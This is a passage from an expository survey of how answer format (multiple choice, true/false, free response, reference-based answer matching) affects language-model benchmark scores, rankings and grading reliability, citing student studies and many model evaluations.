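People show a similar gap between choosing and judging. Couch, Hubbard and Brassil (2018), in *Multiple–True–False Questions Reveal the Limits of the Multiple–Choice Format*, put 36 biology questions into two versions of a university course's exams, taken by 194 students. Each question had the same wording in both versions but was multiple choice in one and multiple true-false in the other, where students had to mark each of the four statements true or false. Each version used each format for half the questions.

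| | Multiple choice | Multiple true-false |
|---|---|---|
| Chose or accepted the correct option | 67% | 81% |
| Chose or accepted the most popular distractor | 20% | 39% |
| Chose or accepted the second distractor | 9% | 31% |
| Chose or accepted the third distractor | 4% | 23% |
| Judged all four statements correctly | – | 36% |

Since 67% chose the right option but only 36% judged every statement correctly, nearly half of those who chose correctly probably misunderstood at least one of the other options. This estimate comes from comparing similar groups, because no student answered the same question in both formats. On a question about how enzymes speed up reactions, 95% chose the right option and 49% judged every statement correctly.

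The average mark nevertheless rose, from 67% in multiple choice to 72% in true-false, where each of the four statements counted separately. After the usual correction for guessing, the averages were about 57% for multiple choice and 44% for true-false, so the true-false questions were harder by this measure. Weak students gained most from the change of format. On questions that more than about three quarters of students answered correctly in multiple choice, the average mark was usually lower in true-false.

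Random guessing could have produced some of the wrong acceptances, so Brassil and Couch (2019), in *Multiple-true-false questions reveal more thoroughly the complexity of student thinking*, fitted a statistical model to the same data. It assumes that students approach a question in one of three ways:

- Students with mastery know the status of every option and answer correctly in both formats.
- Students with partial mastery know the right option but also believe the most popular distractor. They get full credit in multiple choice and make one mistake in true-false.
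- The remaining students use what the paper calls informed reasoning. They accept each option with a probability *aᵢ*, its attractiveness. In true-false, they mostly judge the options independently, with some bias towards marking exactly two statements true.

For multiple choice, the third group's probability of choosing option *i* is its chance of accepting that option alone, divided by the sum of the same chances for all the options. This simplifies to

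*P*(choose *i*) = *oᵢ* / Σ *oⱼ*, where *oᵢ* = *aᵢ*/(1 − *aᵢ*).

In the science example, if the attractiveness of energy, fuel, electricity and matter is 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, students using informed reasoning choose energy 68% of the time and judge an average of 72.5% of the statements correctly. But they get all four right only 23% of the time (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9), if we ignore the bias towards marking two statements true. These figures resemble the real results, except that more of the biology students got all four right, which Brassil and Couch needed the mastery group to explain.

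Adding a group that guesses at random didn't improve the model's fit, and replacing informed reasoning with random guessing made it much worse. The share of students who judged all four statements correctly was close to the estimated share with mastery, whereas the share who chose the correct multiple-choice answer was much higher. But Brassil and Couch estimated mastery from these same answers, without interviewing students or testing them separately, so the agreement doesn't independently confirm what the students knew.

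The students' results show that choosing correctly while believing a wrong option isn't peculiar to language models or to how developers train them. The response model may not carry over to language models, though. Its formula implies that adding an option leaves the odds between any two existing options unchanged, but Rajput and colleagues found that this isn't true of Jev. The students' true-false answers also predicted how many of them would choose each option in multiple choice, while Jev's yes/no judgments were a poorer guide than its own choices. The students could also see all four statements together, unlike a model that receives one option at a time.

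Couch and colleagues also used only questions whose options could be judged independently. They recommend keeping multiple choice when one answer rules out the others, as in a question about what proportion of offspring inherit a trait. They also recommend it when the aim is to compare options, such as several workable treatments for a patient.

### Producing an answer and accepting it

A model that says yes to "energy" as a proposed answer might have written "physical phenomena" in free response. Researchers compare how a model produces and judges answers by asking it for an answer and then asking it whether that answer is correct. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) starts by defining a model as consistent if it says yes to its own answer.

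A model can be consistent in this sense and still be wrong, as when it produces "fuel" and then accepts it. A model that says yes to everything is always consistent. The paper therefore adds randomness to the request for an answer or to the question that checks it.

A model's probability of producing an answer also needn't match its probability of accepting that answer. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, point out that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for the same condition. A good judge accepts both, but a model will produce the more common name more often. The same happens with questions that have several right answers, since a model asked for a noble gas is far more likely to say helium than oganesson.

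They derive how the two probabilities should be related in an ideal agent that never gives an answer it believes to be wrong. Let *V* be the probability that it believes an answer is right, and *G* the probability that it produces the answer when asked for a right one. Then *G* = *Vg*, where *g* is how often it picks this answer when it believes it right. If someone asks for a wrong answer instead, it produces this one with probability *W* = (1 − *V*)*w*, where *w* is how often it picks the answer when it believes it wrong. Dividing one equation by the other gives

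*V*/(1 − *V*) = (*G*/*W*) × (*w*/*g*).

If common phrases come up equally readily in both cases, *w*/*g* is about 1 and *G*/*W* measures how strongly the agent believes the answer. Suppose the agent produces "energy" 60% of the time when asked for a right answer and 0.6% of the time when asked for a wrong one, and produces "kinds of energy" 1% and 0.01% of the time. The ratio is 100 for both phrases, so the agent should accept each with a probability of about 99%, even though it produces "energy" 60 times as often as "kinds of energy".

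The correction proved useful in training, although real models aren't ideal agents and asking them for wrong answers may not work well. Rodriguez and colleagues trained three models so that the corrected score ranked answers in the same order as the models' yes/no judgments. Compared with the best earlier method, this raised the correlation between producing and judging answers by up to 27 percentage points on tests of programming and following instructions. It also made the models' production scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones, by up to 7.3 points.

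They deliberately picked tasks on which models judge answers better than they produce them, whereas the models that Wang and colleagues tested were better at choosing among options than at judging each one separately. Converting a free-response question to yes/no may therefore make it easier, because it supplies a possible answer, while converting a multiple-choice question may make it harder, because it takes away the alternatives.

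## How far scores move when the format changes

Changing a benchmark's format can separately affect a model's absolute score, how models rank, and which questions a model gets right.

Suppose three models score 90%, 70% and 50% on multiple-choice questions, and 70%, 50% and 30% when they write their own answers. Every score falls by 20 points, but the ranking stays the same. The middle model may still get different questions right in the two formats. If success in one format is unrelated to success in the other, it gets 35% of the questions right in both, 35% only in multiple choice, 15% only in writing and 15% in neither. If its correct answers overlap as much as its scores allow, it gets 50% right in both and 20% only in multiple choice.

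The ranking may be enough for choosing between models, but finding out whether a model has learned a particular fact requires checking whether it answers the same questions correctly in both formats.

### The same problems as short answers and true/false questions

The most direct evidence on absolute scores comes from *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, which puts the same 300 arithmetic problems from GSM8K and 300 deduction puzzles from bAbI in every format. A typical puzzle describes people moving between rooms and asks where the milk was before the bedroom. The researchers added two irrelevant facts to each puzzle to make it harder.

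One study tested five models in late 2024. Each problem appeared as a short-answer question, as a multiple-choice question whose last option was "Something else", and as two true/false questions, one proposing the right answer and one proposing a wrong answer. A program marked the final answers. Three trained students marked the reasoning by hand and passed it only if every step was correct.

The table gives the share of correct final answers. Each multiple-choice question has five options, and "Something else" is correct for a fifth of the questions. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

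| Model and task | Short answer | Multiple choice | Right reply is "true" | Right reply is "false" | True/false mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 92.00% | 89.45% | 93.00% | 97.33% | 95.17% |
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 79.60% | 69.67% | 75.67% | 96.67% | 86.17% |
| Llama 3 8B, arithmetic | 75.33% | 66.67% | 73.67% | 86.33% | 80.00% |
| Gemma 7B, arithmetic | 58.67% | 54.33% | 98.33% | 10.00% | 54.17% |
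| Llama 3.2 1B, arithmetic | 48.00% | 11.67% | 47.67% | 37.00% | 42.33% |
| GPT-4o, deduction | 82.33% | 79.00% | 67.67% | 97.00% | 82.33% |
| GPT-3.5, deduction | 52.67% | 30.00% | 16.33% | 92.67% | 54.50% |
| Llama 3 8B, deduction | 53.67% | 59.00% | 77.33% | 88.00% | 82.67% |
| Gemma 7B, deduction | 36.33% | 39.33% | 99.33% | 19.00% | 59.17% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, deduction | 37.67% | 20.67% | 36.33% | 45.00% | 40.67% |

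The paper gives two figures, 19.33% and 45.00%, for Llama 3.2 1B on deduction questions whose correct answer is "false". The table uses 45.00%, which is consistent with the difference between "true" and "false" questions that the paper reports elsewhere.

On deduction, GPT-4o's two true/false scores average to 82.33%, exactly its short-answer score. The true/false average should be higher because of guessing. A model that can solve 82.33% of the puzzles and guesses on the rest should get about 91% of the true/false questions right. GPT-4o scored about nine points less than that, mainly because it leaned towards "false" and rejected almost a third of the right answers. The matching scores therefore aren't good evidence that the two formats measure the same ability.

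The match also disappears when the wording changes. GPT-4o's mean score on deduction fell to 77.83% when a statement replaced the question. When the model was told to solve the puzzle first, its mean was 90.33% with the question and 91.17% with the statement, both close to what the guessing formula predicts.

GPT-3.5's mean on deduction varied even more, from 54.50% with the plain question to 98.00% with the statement and an instruction to solve the puzzle first. It solved only 52.67% of the puzzles in short-answer form. In the 98% condition, it rejected 96% of the wrong answers, but its reasoning passed on only 26.33% of those questions. The wrong answers may have been easy to spot because some of the randomly chosen places may not appear in the story.

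Gemma accepted nearly every proposed answer, right or wrong. On deduction questions, its mean true/false score was 23 points higher than its short-answer score, but the usual correction for guessing reduces that mean to 18%, half its short-answer score. On arithmetic questions that proposed a wrong number, its reasoning was judged correct 45.67% of the time, but it rejected the number 10.00% of the time. So on at least a third of these questions, Gemma reasoned correctly but still did not reject the wrong number.

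According to the paper's summary, the models do better when the right reply is "true". The table supports this for Gemma, and for Llama 3.2 1B on arithmetic. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B did better on both tasks when the right reply was "false", though GPT-4o's difference on arithmetic wasn't statistically significant. But when the prompt was worded as a statement and told the models to solve the problem first, all five did better on deduction when the right reply was "true".

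### Solving a problem and recording the answer

On arithmetic, the format mostly affected how the models recorded their answers and had little effect on how well they solved the problems. GPT-3.5's reasoning received a passing grade on 78% to 81% of the problems in every format in the main comparison, while its score for final answers ranged from 16.67% to 96.67%. The lowest score came from a multiple-choice test in which "Something else" was always correct, but models often chose the listed number closest to their own result.

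In deduction, by contrast, the reasoning itself got worse. GPT-4o solved 82.33% of the puzzles in short-answer form, but its reasoning passed on only 59.33% of the true/false questions that proposed the right answer and 68.33% of those that proposed a wrong one.

One printed example shows why the researchers added the instruction to solve first. A problem about sharing three dozen eggs among four children comes with the proposed answer 23, which seems to belong to a different problem. GPT-4o replied "True", then calculated nine eggs per child and concluded that the statement "each child receives 9 eggs" was true. When told to solve the problem first, it calculated nine again, changed the question to "Is the answer 9?", and still answered "True".

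Even the wording of the two replies can matter. Replacing "True or False" with "Yes or No" lowered GPT-3.5's arithmetic score from 75.67% to 49.00%. When the model was told to solve the problem first, the two scores were nearly the same, at 80.33% and 80.00%. The "True or False" figures match those for questions whose right reply is "true", so the fall means that GPT-3.5 accepted fewer right answers. It may have leaned more towards "no", which would have made it better at rejecting wrong answers, but the paper gives no "Yes or No" figures for wrong answers.

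### Different questions in each format

Studies that use different questions for each format can't separate the effect of the format from that of the questions. Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 on practice questions for a certificate in Scrum, a way of organising software teams. The models averaged 94.45% on single-answer multiple choice, 88.2% on multi-select questions and 87.5% on true/false questions.

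Each of these figures comes from only 32 questions, so one question is worth about three points. No question appears in more than one format. Vilar and colleagues discuss two true/false questions that all three models got wrong. One is whether "the Product Backlog might commit to a Product Goal", which is false according to the answer key because the commitment is compulsory. If both were in the sample, they would account for 6.25 points, nearly the whole difference between true/false and single-answer questions. A multiple-choice question that depended on the word "might" could be just as hard.

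The formats are also scored differently. Multi-select answers are scored by exact match, while blind guessing gets half of the true/false questions right. Vilar and colleagues acknowledge that the samples are small. They had 249 true/false and 591 single-answer questions available, but used 32 of each to keep the formats balanced.

*EduArt* (2026), a benchmark on art history, has 871 questions in seven formats. As in the Scrum study, each question appears in only one format, but the results differ. True/false questions were not significantly harder than single-answer ones, and the models' odds of being right were 1.66 times as high on multi-select questions as on single-answer ones, after adjusting for differences such as language and the use of images. The Scrum study found multi-select questions harder than single-answer ones. Such disagreement is unsurprising when each format has its own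 questions.

### Scores with and without options

Studies that put the same questions to newer models in two formats mostly compare multiple choice with free answers. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, about one day's BBC news in both formats. Across 850 pairs of answers, the chatbots scored 86.9% with five options and 70.2% to 71.1% without them, depending on which of three models graded the free answers.

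Guessing explains only part of this difference. A chatbot that can produce 71% of the answers and guesses among five options on the rest should score about 77%. The other ten points must come from the options helping in some other way, such as reminding the chatbot of the right answer or letting it rule out wrong ones. The difference was smallest for Gemini 3 Pro, at 11 points, and largest for GPT-4o mini, at 22.

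Multiple-choice options can also hide calculation mistakes. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found that models scored 12 to 39 points lower when they had to compute an answer than when they chose one from a list. When a model's computed answer was far off, the model often reached the same wrong value in the multiple-choice version and then picked the nearest option.

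Giving a model answer options can lower its score. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) asked three models how urgently 60 patients needed care. With cases described in natural language, the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 16.7 points higher in free text than in multiple choice, while a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 10 points lower in free text. The small model's gain came mostly from cases where neighbouring levels of urgency were both plausible. When the right answer was option C, it scored 10% in multiple choice and 80% in free text.

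Per-option conversion can also raise or lower the score of a single model. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) asked models about pictures, using lists whose options differed in length. It then asked a yes/no question about each option and recorded the option with the highest probability of "yes". These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one set of questions:

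| Options | Choosing from the list | Separate yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| The right one is shorter than the others | 26.6% | 69.1% |
| All are equally short | 61.0% | 51.3% |

When the options appeared in one list, the model tended not to choose short ones. Asking about each option separately largely removed that tendency, but it also removed the comparison that helped the model choose among similar options. The change in score therefore depends on how the original benchmark's writers chose its distractors.

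### Whether the ranking stays the same

Rankings often stay the same even when every score changes. The six chatbots in the news study ranked in the same order in both formats, whichever model graded them, and models' scores on the old and new versions of TruthfulQA were closely correlated.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this on a larger scale in *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*. They turned GSM8K into a multiple-choice benchmark called GSM-MC, using wrong answers from 60 models as distractors. With four options, models' scores had an average correlation of 0.859 with their scores on the original benchmark. The correlation fell to 0.705 when the distractors were random numbers near the right answer, so real mistakes seem to make better distractors.

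But this correlation is weak evidence that the two versions test the same ability. On the original GSM8K, a model writes out its working. On GSM-MC, a program compares the model's scores for the option letters immediately after the question, so the model writes no working, which cut the time to test one model from seven hours to 13 minutes. Stronger models tend to be better both at working through a problem and at picking a plausible number, so scores on the two versions can rise together even though the tasks differ. The models' scores also ranged from chance to 61%, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get.

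Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest caution about formats with only two possible replies. They compared questions by which of 40 models got them right. The two-option questions split into two groups by whether the right answer was A or B, because some models tended to choose A and others B. With four or more options, the pattern was much closer to that of the original questions.

Rankings change most easily when models differ in their bias toward answering "true" or "false". In the deduction puzzles, GPT-4o was almost 29 points ahead of Llama 3 8B in short answers, but on the plain true/false questions, Llama 3 8B got 496 of 600 right and GPT-4o got 494. Using only questions whose correct answer is "true" would have put Gemma first on both tasks.

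Training can have a similar effect. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* compares two versions of GLM4-9B trained on equal numbers of examples. One was trained only on multiple-choice questions, while the other was trained on a random 30% of the questions in four formats and the rest in multiple choice.

| Test format | Multiple-choice training | Mixed training |
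|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 53.2% | 51.6% |
| True/false | 63.5% | 73.9% |
| Fill in the blank | 22.6% | 28.0% |
| Open answer | 26.6% | 30.7% |

The version trained on multiple choice ranks first in that format and second in the other three. Its multiple-choice score is more than five points higher than the untrained model's, but its score on open answers is the same. A developer who trains heavily for one format can therefore climb a ranking in that format without improving elsewhere. Chandak and colleagues also found that rankings change when answer matching replaces multiple choice.

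Tests of social bias can be just as sensitive to format. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave three models 360 questions, such as whether the boy or the girl in a short story is bad at maths. The models chose from a list, rated their agreement with a statement, or answered freely. Mistral-7B showed the most bias of the three models when choosing from a list and the least when answering freely.

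Part of the reversal comes from models declining to name anyone in free answers. A fourth model categorized those answers and may have labeled too many as undecided. The formats also involve somewhat different decisions, since a model can agree with two statements even if it could choose only one of them from a list. Merzlyakova and colleagues varied the agreement scale from two to ten points, and results on the two-point scale, which is closest to a yes/no question, differed substantially from all the others. All three tested models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may be less sensitive to the format.

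### Whether the same questions come out right

Models' total scores can correlate strongly between two formats even if each model gets different questions right in each format. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared multiple choice with human-marked long answers on 100 Chinese questions about maternity and infant care. The correlation across questions was 0.39 for GPT-4, 0.7 for GPT-3.5 and 0.33 for the small model ChatGLM-6B.

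This doesn't contradict the 0.859 for GSM-MC, because the two studies correlate different things. Zhang and colleagues compared the total scores of many models, whereas Li and colleagues compared one model's successes question by question. If a model gets *a* questions right in both formats, *b* only in multiple choice, *c* only in the long answer and *d* in neither, the correlation is

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

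φ can't reach 1 when a model's scores in the two formats differ. For the model that scores 70% in multiple choice and 50% in writing, φ is at most 0.65, even if every question it gets right in writing is one it also gets right in multiple choice. A value of 0.7 is therefore fairly high agreement, although Li and colleagues call all three of their correlations remarkably low. The values for GPT-4 and ChatGLM-6B are low enough that each model could be getting many questions right in only one format.

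Newer models also give different results in the two formats. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) asked five commercial models about long recordings and graded their open answers from 0 to 1. In 21% of cases, the model chose the right option and gave a good open answer (at least 0.8). In 15% it failed at both, in 19% it succeeded only in multiple choice, and in 6% only in the open answer. In the remaining 39%, the open answer was partly right. Without those cases, the correlation between success in the two formats (φ) is about 0.23.

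The 6% shows that options can mislead a model that would otherwise answer correctly. On one question about summarising a recording, all five models gave the right answer in their own words, but four chose a more dramatic distractor when given the options. Seeing the options together can also help, since Wang and colleagues found that models judging each option separately often accept wrong ones on questions they always answer correctly in multiple choice.

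The multi-format training study has the largest set of matched questions that includes true/false versions. Its researchers rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions in the other three formats, with three wordings of each. A model solves a question in a given format if it answers at least two of the three wordings correctly. GLM4-9B, before any of the extra training, produced these results:

| Measure | Share of questions solved |
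|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 47.7% |
| True/false | 62.6% |
| Fill in the blank | 24.8% |
| Open answer | 26.6% |
| At least one format | 76.7% |
| All four formats | 12.1% |

Of the questions the model solved in at least one format, it solved only about one in six in all of them. But the 76.7% overstates what it knew, because a model that picks true or false at random for each wording would still get at least two out of three right, and so solve the question in that format, about half the time.

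The model answers 12.1% of the questions correctly in all four formats. That share would be about 2% if successes in the four formats were unrelated, and it can't exceed 24.8%, the model's score on the fill-in-the-blank format, which is its lowest. The model's knowledge therefore carries over between formats to a considerable extent, but when it solves a question by filling in the blank, it fails the same question in at least one other format about half the time.

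After correction for guessing, the true/false score is 25%, almost the same as the scores for fill-in-the-blank and open answers. As with GPT-4o's average on deduction, this similarity doesn't show that the formats measure the same thing, because the model may be solving different questions in each. Some of the inconsistency also comes from the rewriting. People who checked a sample of the rewritten questions judged that 91.7% kept the original answer, so a model could fail some of the others because the correct answer had changed.

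Larger models were more consistent across formats. GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of the questions in all four formats, compared with 12.1% for the 9-billion-parameter version. Training the smaller model on questions that each appeared in all four formats raised its figure to 19.6%, while multiple-choice training left it at 12.1%.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning gives a model more opportunity to use the information in a question, including any answer options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on questions from 15 benchmarks, with and without options. The models included OpenAI's o3 and several other reasoning models, which always write out their reasoning before answering. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning.

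Raman and colleagues account for guessing by comparing the score with options to the score the guessing formula predicts from the answers given without options. o3 scored 77.34% without options, so guessing on the remaining questions would raise its score to about 83% with four options. If it had scored 90%, knowledge and guessing would not explain about seven of its correct answers per hundred questions.

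Models may score higher with options because they work out an answer and then pick the closest option. Reasoning models did this in only about 23% of the cases where they were right with options and wrong without them. Strict grading may explain some of the other cases. A program marked the free answers by checking whether numbers and formulas were equal, so it would reject a correct answer in a form it couldn't read. Raman and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding questions whose official answers failed the same check.

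The order of the steps also mattered. When models without built-in reasoning had to work out an answer before seeing the options and then choose immediately, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well they did without options. A similar instruction to solve first, in the true/false study, brought GPT-4o's scores on deduction close to what guessing alone would predict.

There seems to be no matched comparison of yes/no questions with free answers for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, at least for questions with an answer key. Huang's trials with recent models come close, but they used moral dilemmas. The existing evidence suggests two opposing effects. Solving a problem before giving a verdict might stop a model from answering "yes" or "no" by habit. But a yes/no question also supplies a possible answer, which a reasoning model could check even if it couldn't find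 that answer alone.

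## Grading free answers with another model

The case for conversion assumes that machines cannot reliably grade free answers, which is largely true of programs that follow fixed rules. The 2025 paper on VMCBench, a multiple-choice benchmark about pictures, took open questions from three datasets and graded models' answers both with a fixed rule that compares a reply with the answer key and with a GPT model. If both methods worked, they would give high scores to the same models, but the correlations between the two sets of scores were 0.09, 0.19 and 0.00. The rule gave no credit for "Two sinks" where the key had "2", or for "Streetlights" where it had "street lights".

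The team then converted the questions to multiple choice, which a program can grade exactly. The multiple-choice scores correlated with the GPT model's grades for the open answers at 0.85, 0.71 and 0.97.

These results are evidence against grading by fixed rules but not against grading by a model, because the team treated the GPT model's grades as correct. They objected to using it directly because its grades changed between versions. For the same answer, one version of GPT-4o tended to give 0.9 and a later one 1.0. All six examples the team printed show this kind of difference, so two graders limited to "correct" or "incorrect" would probably have agreed on every one.

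### How answer matching works

Answer matching limits a grading model to that kind of decision. It has four steps:

1. The benchmark's builder chooses a question that is clear without options and has one correct answer, and writes that answer down as the reference.
2. The model being tested receives only the question and answers in its own words.
3. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the reference and the answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same in the context of the question.
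4. A program records the matcher's decision as right or wrong.

The matcher therefore answers a yes/no question. *SENECA* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, prompts its matcher to judge whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one and allows only "yes" or "no" as a reply. *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests the memory of AI agents, also restricts its grader, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, to "yes" or "no", but the grader must consider whether the answer is complete and relevant as well as whether its meaning matches.

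When the grader answers the yes/no question instead of the tested model, the tested model never sees a proposed answer, so it can't score by guessing yes or by picking up clues from the wording. The grader may still be biased towards yes, but the same grader marks every model in the comparison.

Answer matching gives the model a reference answer, unlike the better-known method of asking a model to judge an answer without one. If the reply to the science question is "fuel", a judge needs some knowledge of physics to reject it, while a matcher given the reference "energy" only has to recognize that fuel and energy are different things. Formally, the judge decides whether the reply *R* belongs to the set *A* of all correct answers, while the matcher decides whether *R* is equivalent to one known member, *a*.

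Grading against a reference can also reject acceptable answers. A matcher would reject "physical phenomena" even if a teacher would accept it. Chandak and colleagues describe a task that asks for any network containing a loop. Checking a network for a loop is easy, but comparing it with a reference network is harder and would fail most correct answers.

### Agreement with the correct grade

To compare grading methods, Chandak and colleagues used Scott's π, which measures how far two sets of grades agree beyond what chance would produce. If *Pₒ* is the share of answers on which they agree and *Pₑ* is the share expected by chance, then

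π = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*)/(1 − *Pₑ*), where *Pₑ* = *m*² + (1 − *m*)².

Here *m* is the average share of answers marked correct across the two sets of grades. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right and a useless grader marks every answer correct. The grader agrees with the correct grade 70% of the time, but *m* is 0.85 and *Pₑ* is 0.745, so π is −0.18.

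They first tested the methods on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check by rule. The model being tested was Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Agreement with the correct grade (π) |
|---|---|
| Pick the option the model finds most probable after seeing only the question | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Separate true/false question for each option | 0.43 |
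| Judge without a reference (DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters) | 0.72 |
| Matcher (Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Matcher (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.98 |

The same large model graded much better with a reference answer than without one, and a matcher about 400 times smaller did almost as well. In multiple choice, 85% of the disagreements were questions the tested model got right with options but wrong in its own words.

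The third row is per-option conversion with all-options scoring, which Chandak and colleagues call "multiple choice verification" and take from a 2025 benchmark by Götting and colleagues. This method gave Qwen2.5-7B about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But with those averages, a π of 0.43 means the two results differ on about 28% of the questions. For the small matcher, the corresponding figure is about 1.5%. Converted questions can therefore give nearly the right overall score but still be unreliable for identifying which problems a model can solve.

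The comparison favours matching in one respect, because a matcher grades an answer whose correct grade is already known, while the other formats need new replies from the tested model. A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so part of the 28% could be variation between attempts. Comparing two sets of free answers from the same model would show how large that part is.

Having a model judge each option separately is closer to free response than multiple choice is, partly because the model can no longer rely on one of the options being right. On both MATH and MMLU-Pro, models of various sizes had close to the same accuracy with separate judgments as in free response, though small models were worse at judging.

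### Answers in ordinary language

Mathematical answers are unusually easy to compare, so Chandak and colleagues also tested the methods on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. They proceeded as follows:

1. For MMLU-Pro, a model rated how well each question worked without its options. This left about 5,500 of 12,000 questions, from which they drew 800, balanced across subjects. They kept all of GPQA-Diamond.
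2. Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, answered in their own words. Each answered 200 of the MMLU-Pro questions and all the GPQA-Diamond ones.
3. Two of the researchers independently compared the answers with the references, using web searches and calculators. They also rated whether each question was specific enough and had only one correct answer.
4. They kept the questions that both of them considered suitable, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

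Recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Even Qwen3-4B, a small model, came close. Judges without a reference did worse, and multiple choice and per-option conversion did worse still. In more than 80% of their errors, the two leading judges, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, accepted answers that the humans had rejected.

These results show that models can compare two answers as reliably as people can, but not that the grades are correct. The human graders couldn't answer such specialised questions unaided, so they compared answers with the same references the matcher used. If a reference was wrong, the humans and the matcher would make the same mistake, and a judge who knew the right answer would appear wrong.

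Changing the grading method also changed which models ranked highest. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on another model's reasoning fell considerably in the rankings when they had to answer in their own words, while several smaller commercial models, such as GPT-4o mini, rose. On GPQA-Diamond, the best score without answer options was about 60%, and models scored over 20 points lower than they did with options. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but they show that a benchmark can look nearly solved in one format and not in another.

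Switching between three matchers, by contrast, caused no significant changes in rank. Nor was there any sign that matchers favoured their own answers.

In a comparison of 17 models, answer matching cost no more in total than multiple choice, even with the grading model included. Most of the money went to the tested models' replies, which were longer when the question had options. Models typically solved the problem first, and if their answer wasn't on the list, they tried again or went through the options one by one. Per-option conversion would probably cost more than either method, because a question with ten options needs ten replies.

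Grading free answers with another model is fairly new. Chandak and colleagues argue that models from 2023 were too unreliable at matching answers to references, so researchers who converted questions then had good reason to doubt machine grading. Those doubts are now largely unfounded for short answers with a single reference.

### Rewriting questions so that a program can check them

A builder who doesn't want to depend on a matcher can rewrite each question so that a rule is enough. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, describe a system called ReVeL that sorts multiple-choice questions into four groups and treats each differently:

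- **Numbers.** The rewritten question specifies the units and the form of the answer. A question about a refrigerator, for example, asks for its efficiency and its power in kilowatts, separated by a comma.
- **Keywords.** The question stays almost the same, and a model lists the acceptable variants of the answer, such as "BMW" and "Bayerische Motoren Werke".
- **True/false lists.** If a question depends on its options, each option becomes a statement, and the model replies with a list such as "True, False, False, False, False".
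- **Open answers.** The rest become short free-response questions, which a model grades.

The table shows how the questions in four benchmarks divided. All but MMLU-Pro involve pictures.

| Benchmark | Number | Keyword | True/false list | Open answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA (physics and chemistry) | 39.0% | 6.6% | 50.3% | 4.1% |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 31.3% | 33.5% | 18.2% | 17.0% |
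| MME-RealWorld (everyday scenes) | 3.3% | 55.7% | 12.6% | 28.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.7% | 19.6% | 19.9% | 20.8% |

A program can therefore grade between 72% and 96% of the questions. In a check of 600 replies, this mixed system gave the correct grade 98.5% of the time, compared with 97.3% when GPT-4.1 mini graded everything. The difference is about seven replies, and GPT-4.1 mini alone did slightly better on MMMU. The remaining errors mostly involved expressions that people can write in many ways, such as a range of numbers, which is a long-standing problem with string matching.

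ReVeL still uses true/false questions as a fallback for questions that make no sense without their options, including half of those in EMMA. The model sees all the statements at once and can compare them, so this isn't quite per-option conversion.

Liu and colleagues report that models marked too many statements as true. Of the lists GPT-5 got wrong, 72% contained more than one "True", compared with 84% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are weaker evidence of a bias than they appear, because if a model flipped a coin for each of four statements, 73% of its wrong lists would contain more than one "True". With more statements, the share would be higher.

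Scores fell substantially after rewriting, with GPT-5 dropping from 79.2% to 59.5% on MMMU and from 84.6% to 67.6% on MMLU-Pro. Some of that fall comes from removing the options, but some must come from the new formats, since a model gets credit for a true/false list only if it gets every entry right.

### Putting the yes/no questions to the grader

Short references don't work for summaries, conversations or advice, where good answers can differ in almost every word. In *Ask, Don’t Judge* (2026), Cho, Chawla and colleagues propose BinEval, which leaves the free answer as it is and splits the grading into yes/no questions. It works in four steps:

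1. A model reads the instructions for the task and lists what a good answer has to do.
2. It turns each requirement into one or more yes/no questions and groups them by quality, such as coherence or factual consistency. For a summary, one question might be whether every date in it appears in the source.
3. A grading model answers each question separately for each piece of writing.
4. A program calculates the share of yeses for each quality and for the whole set.

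The overall score is the fraction of questions answered yes, (1/*N*)Σ*fᵢ*, where *N* is the number of questions and *fᵢ* is 1 if the answer to question *i* is yes and 0 if it is no. A quality with more questions therefore counts more toward the score, unless the builder adds weights.

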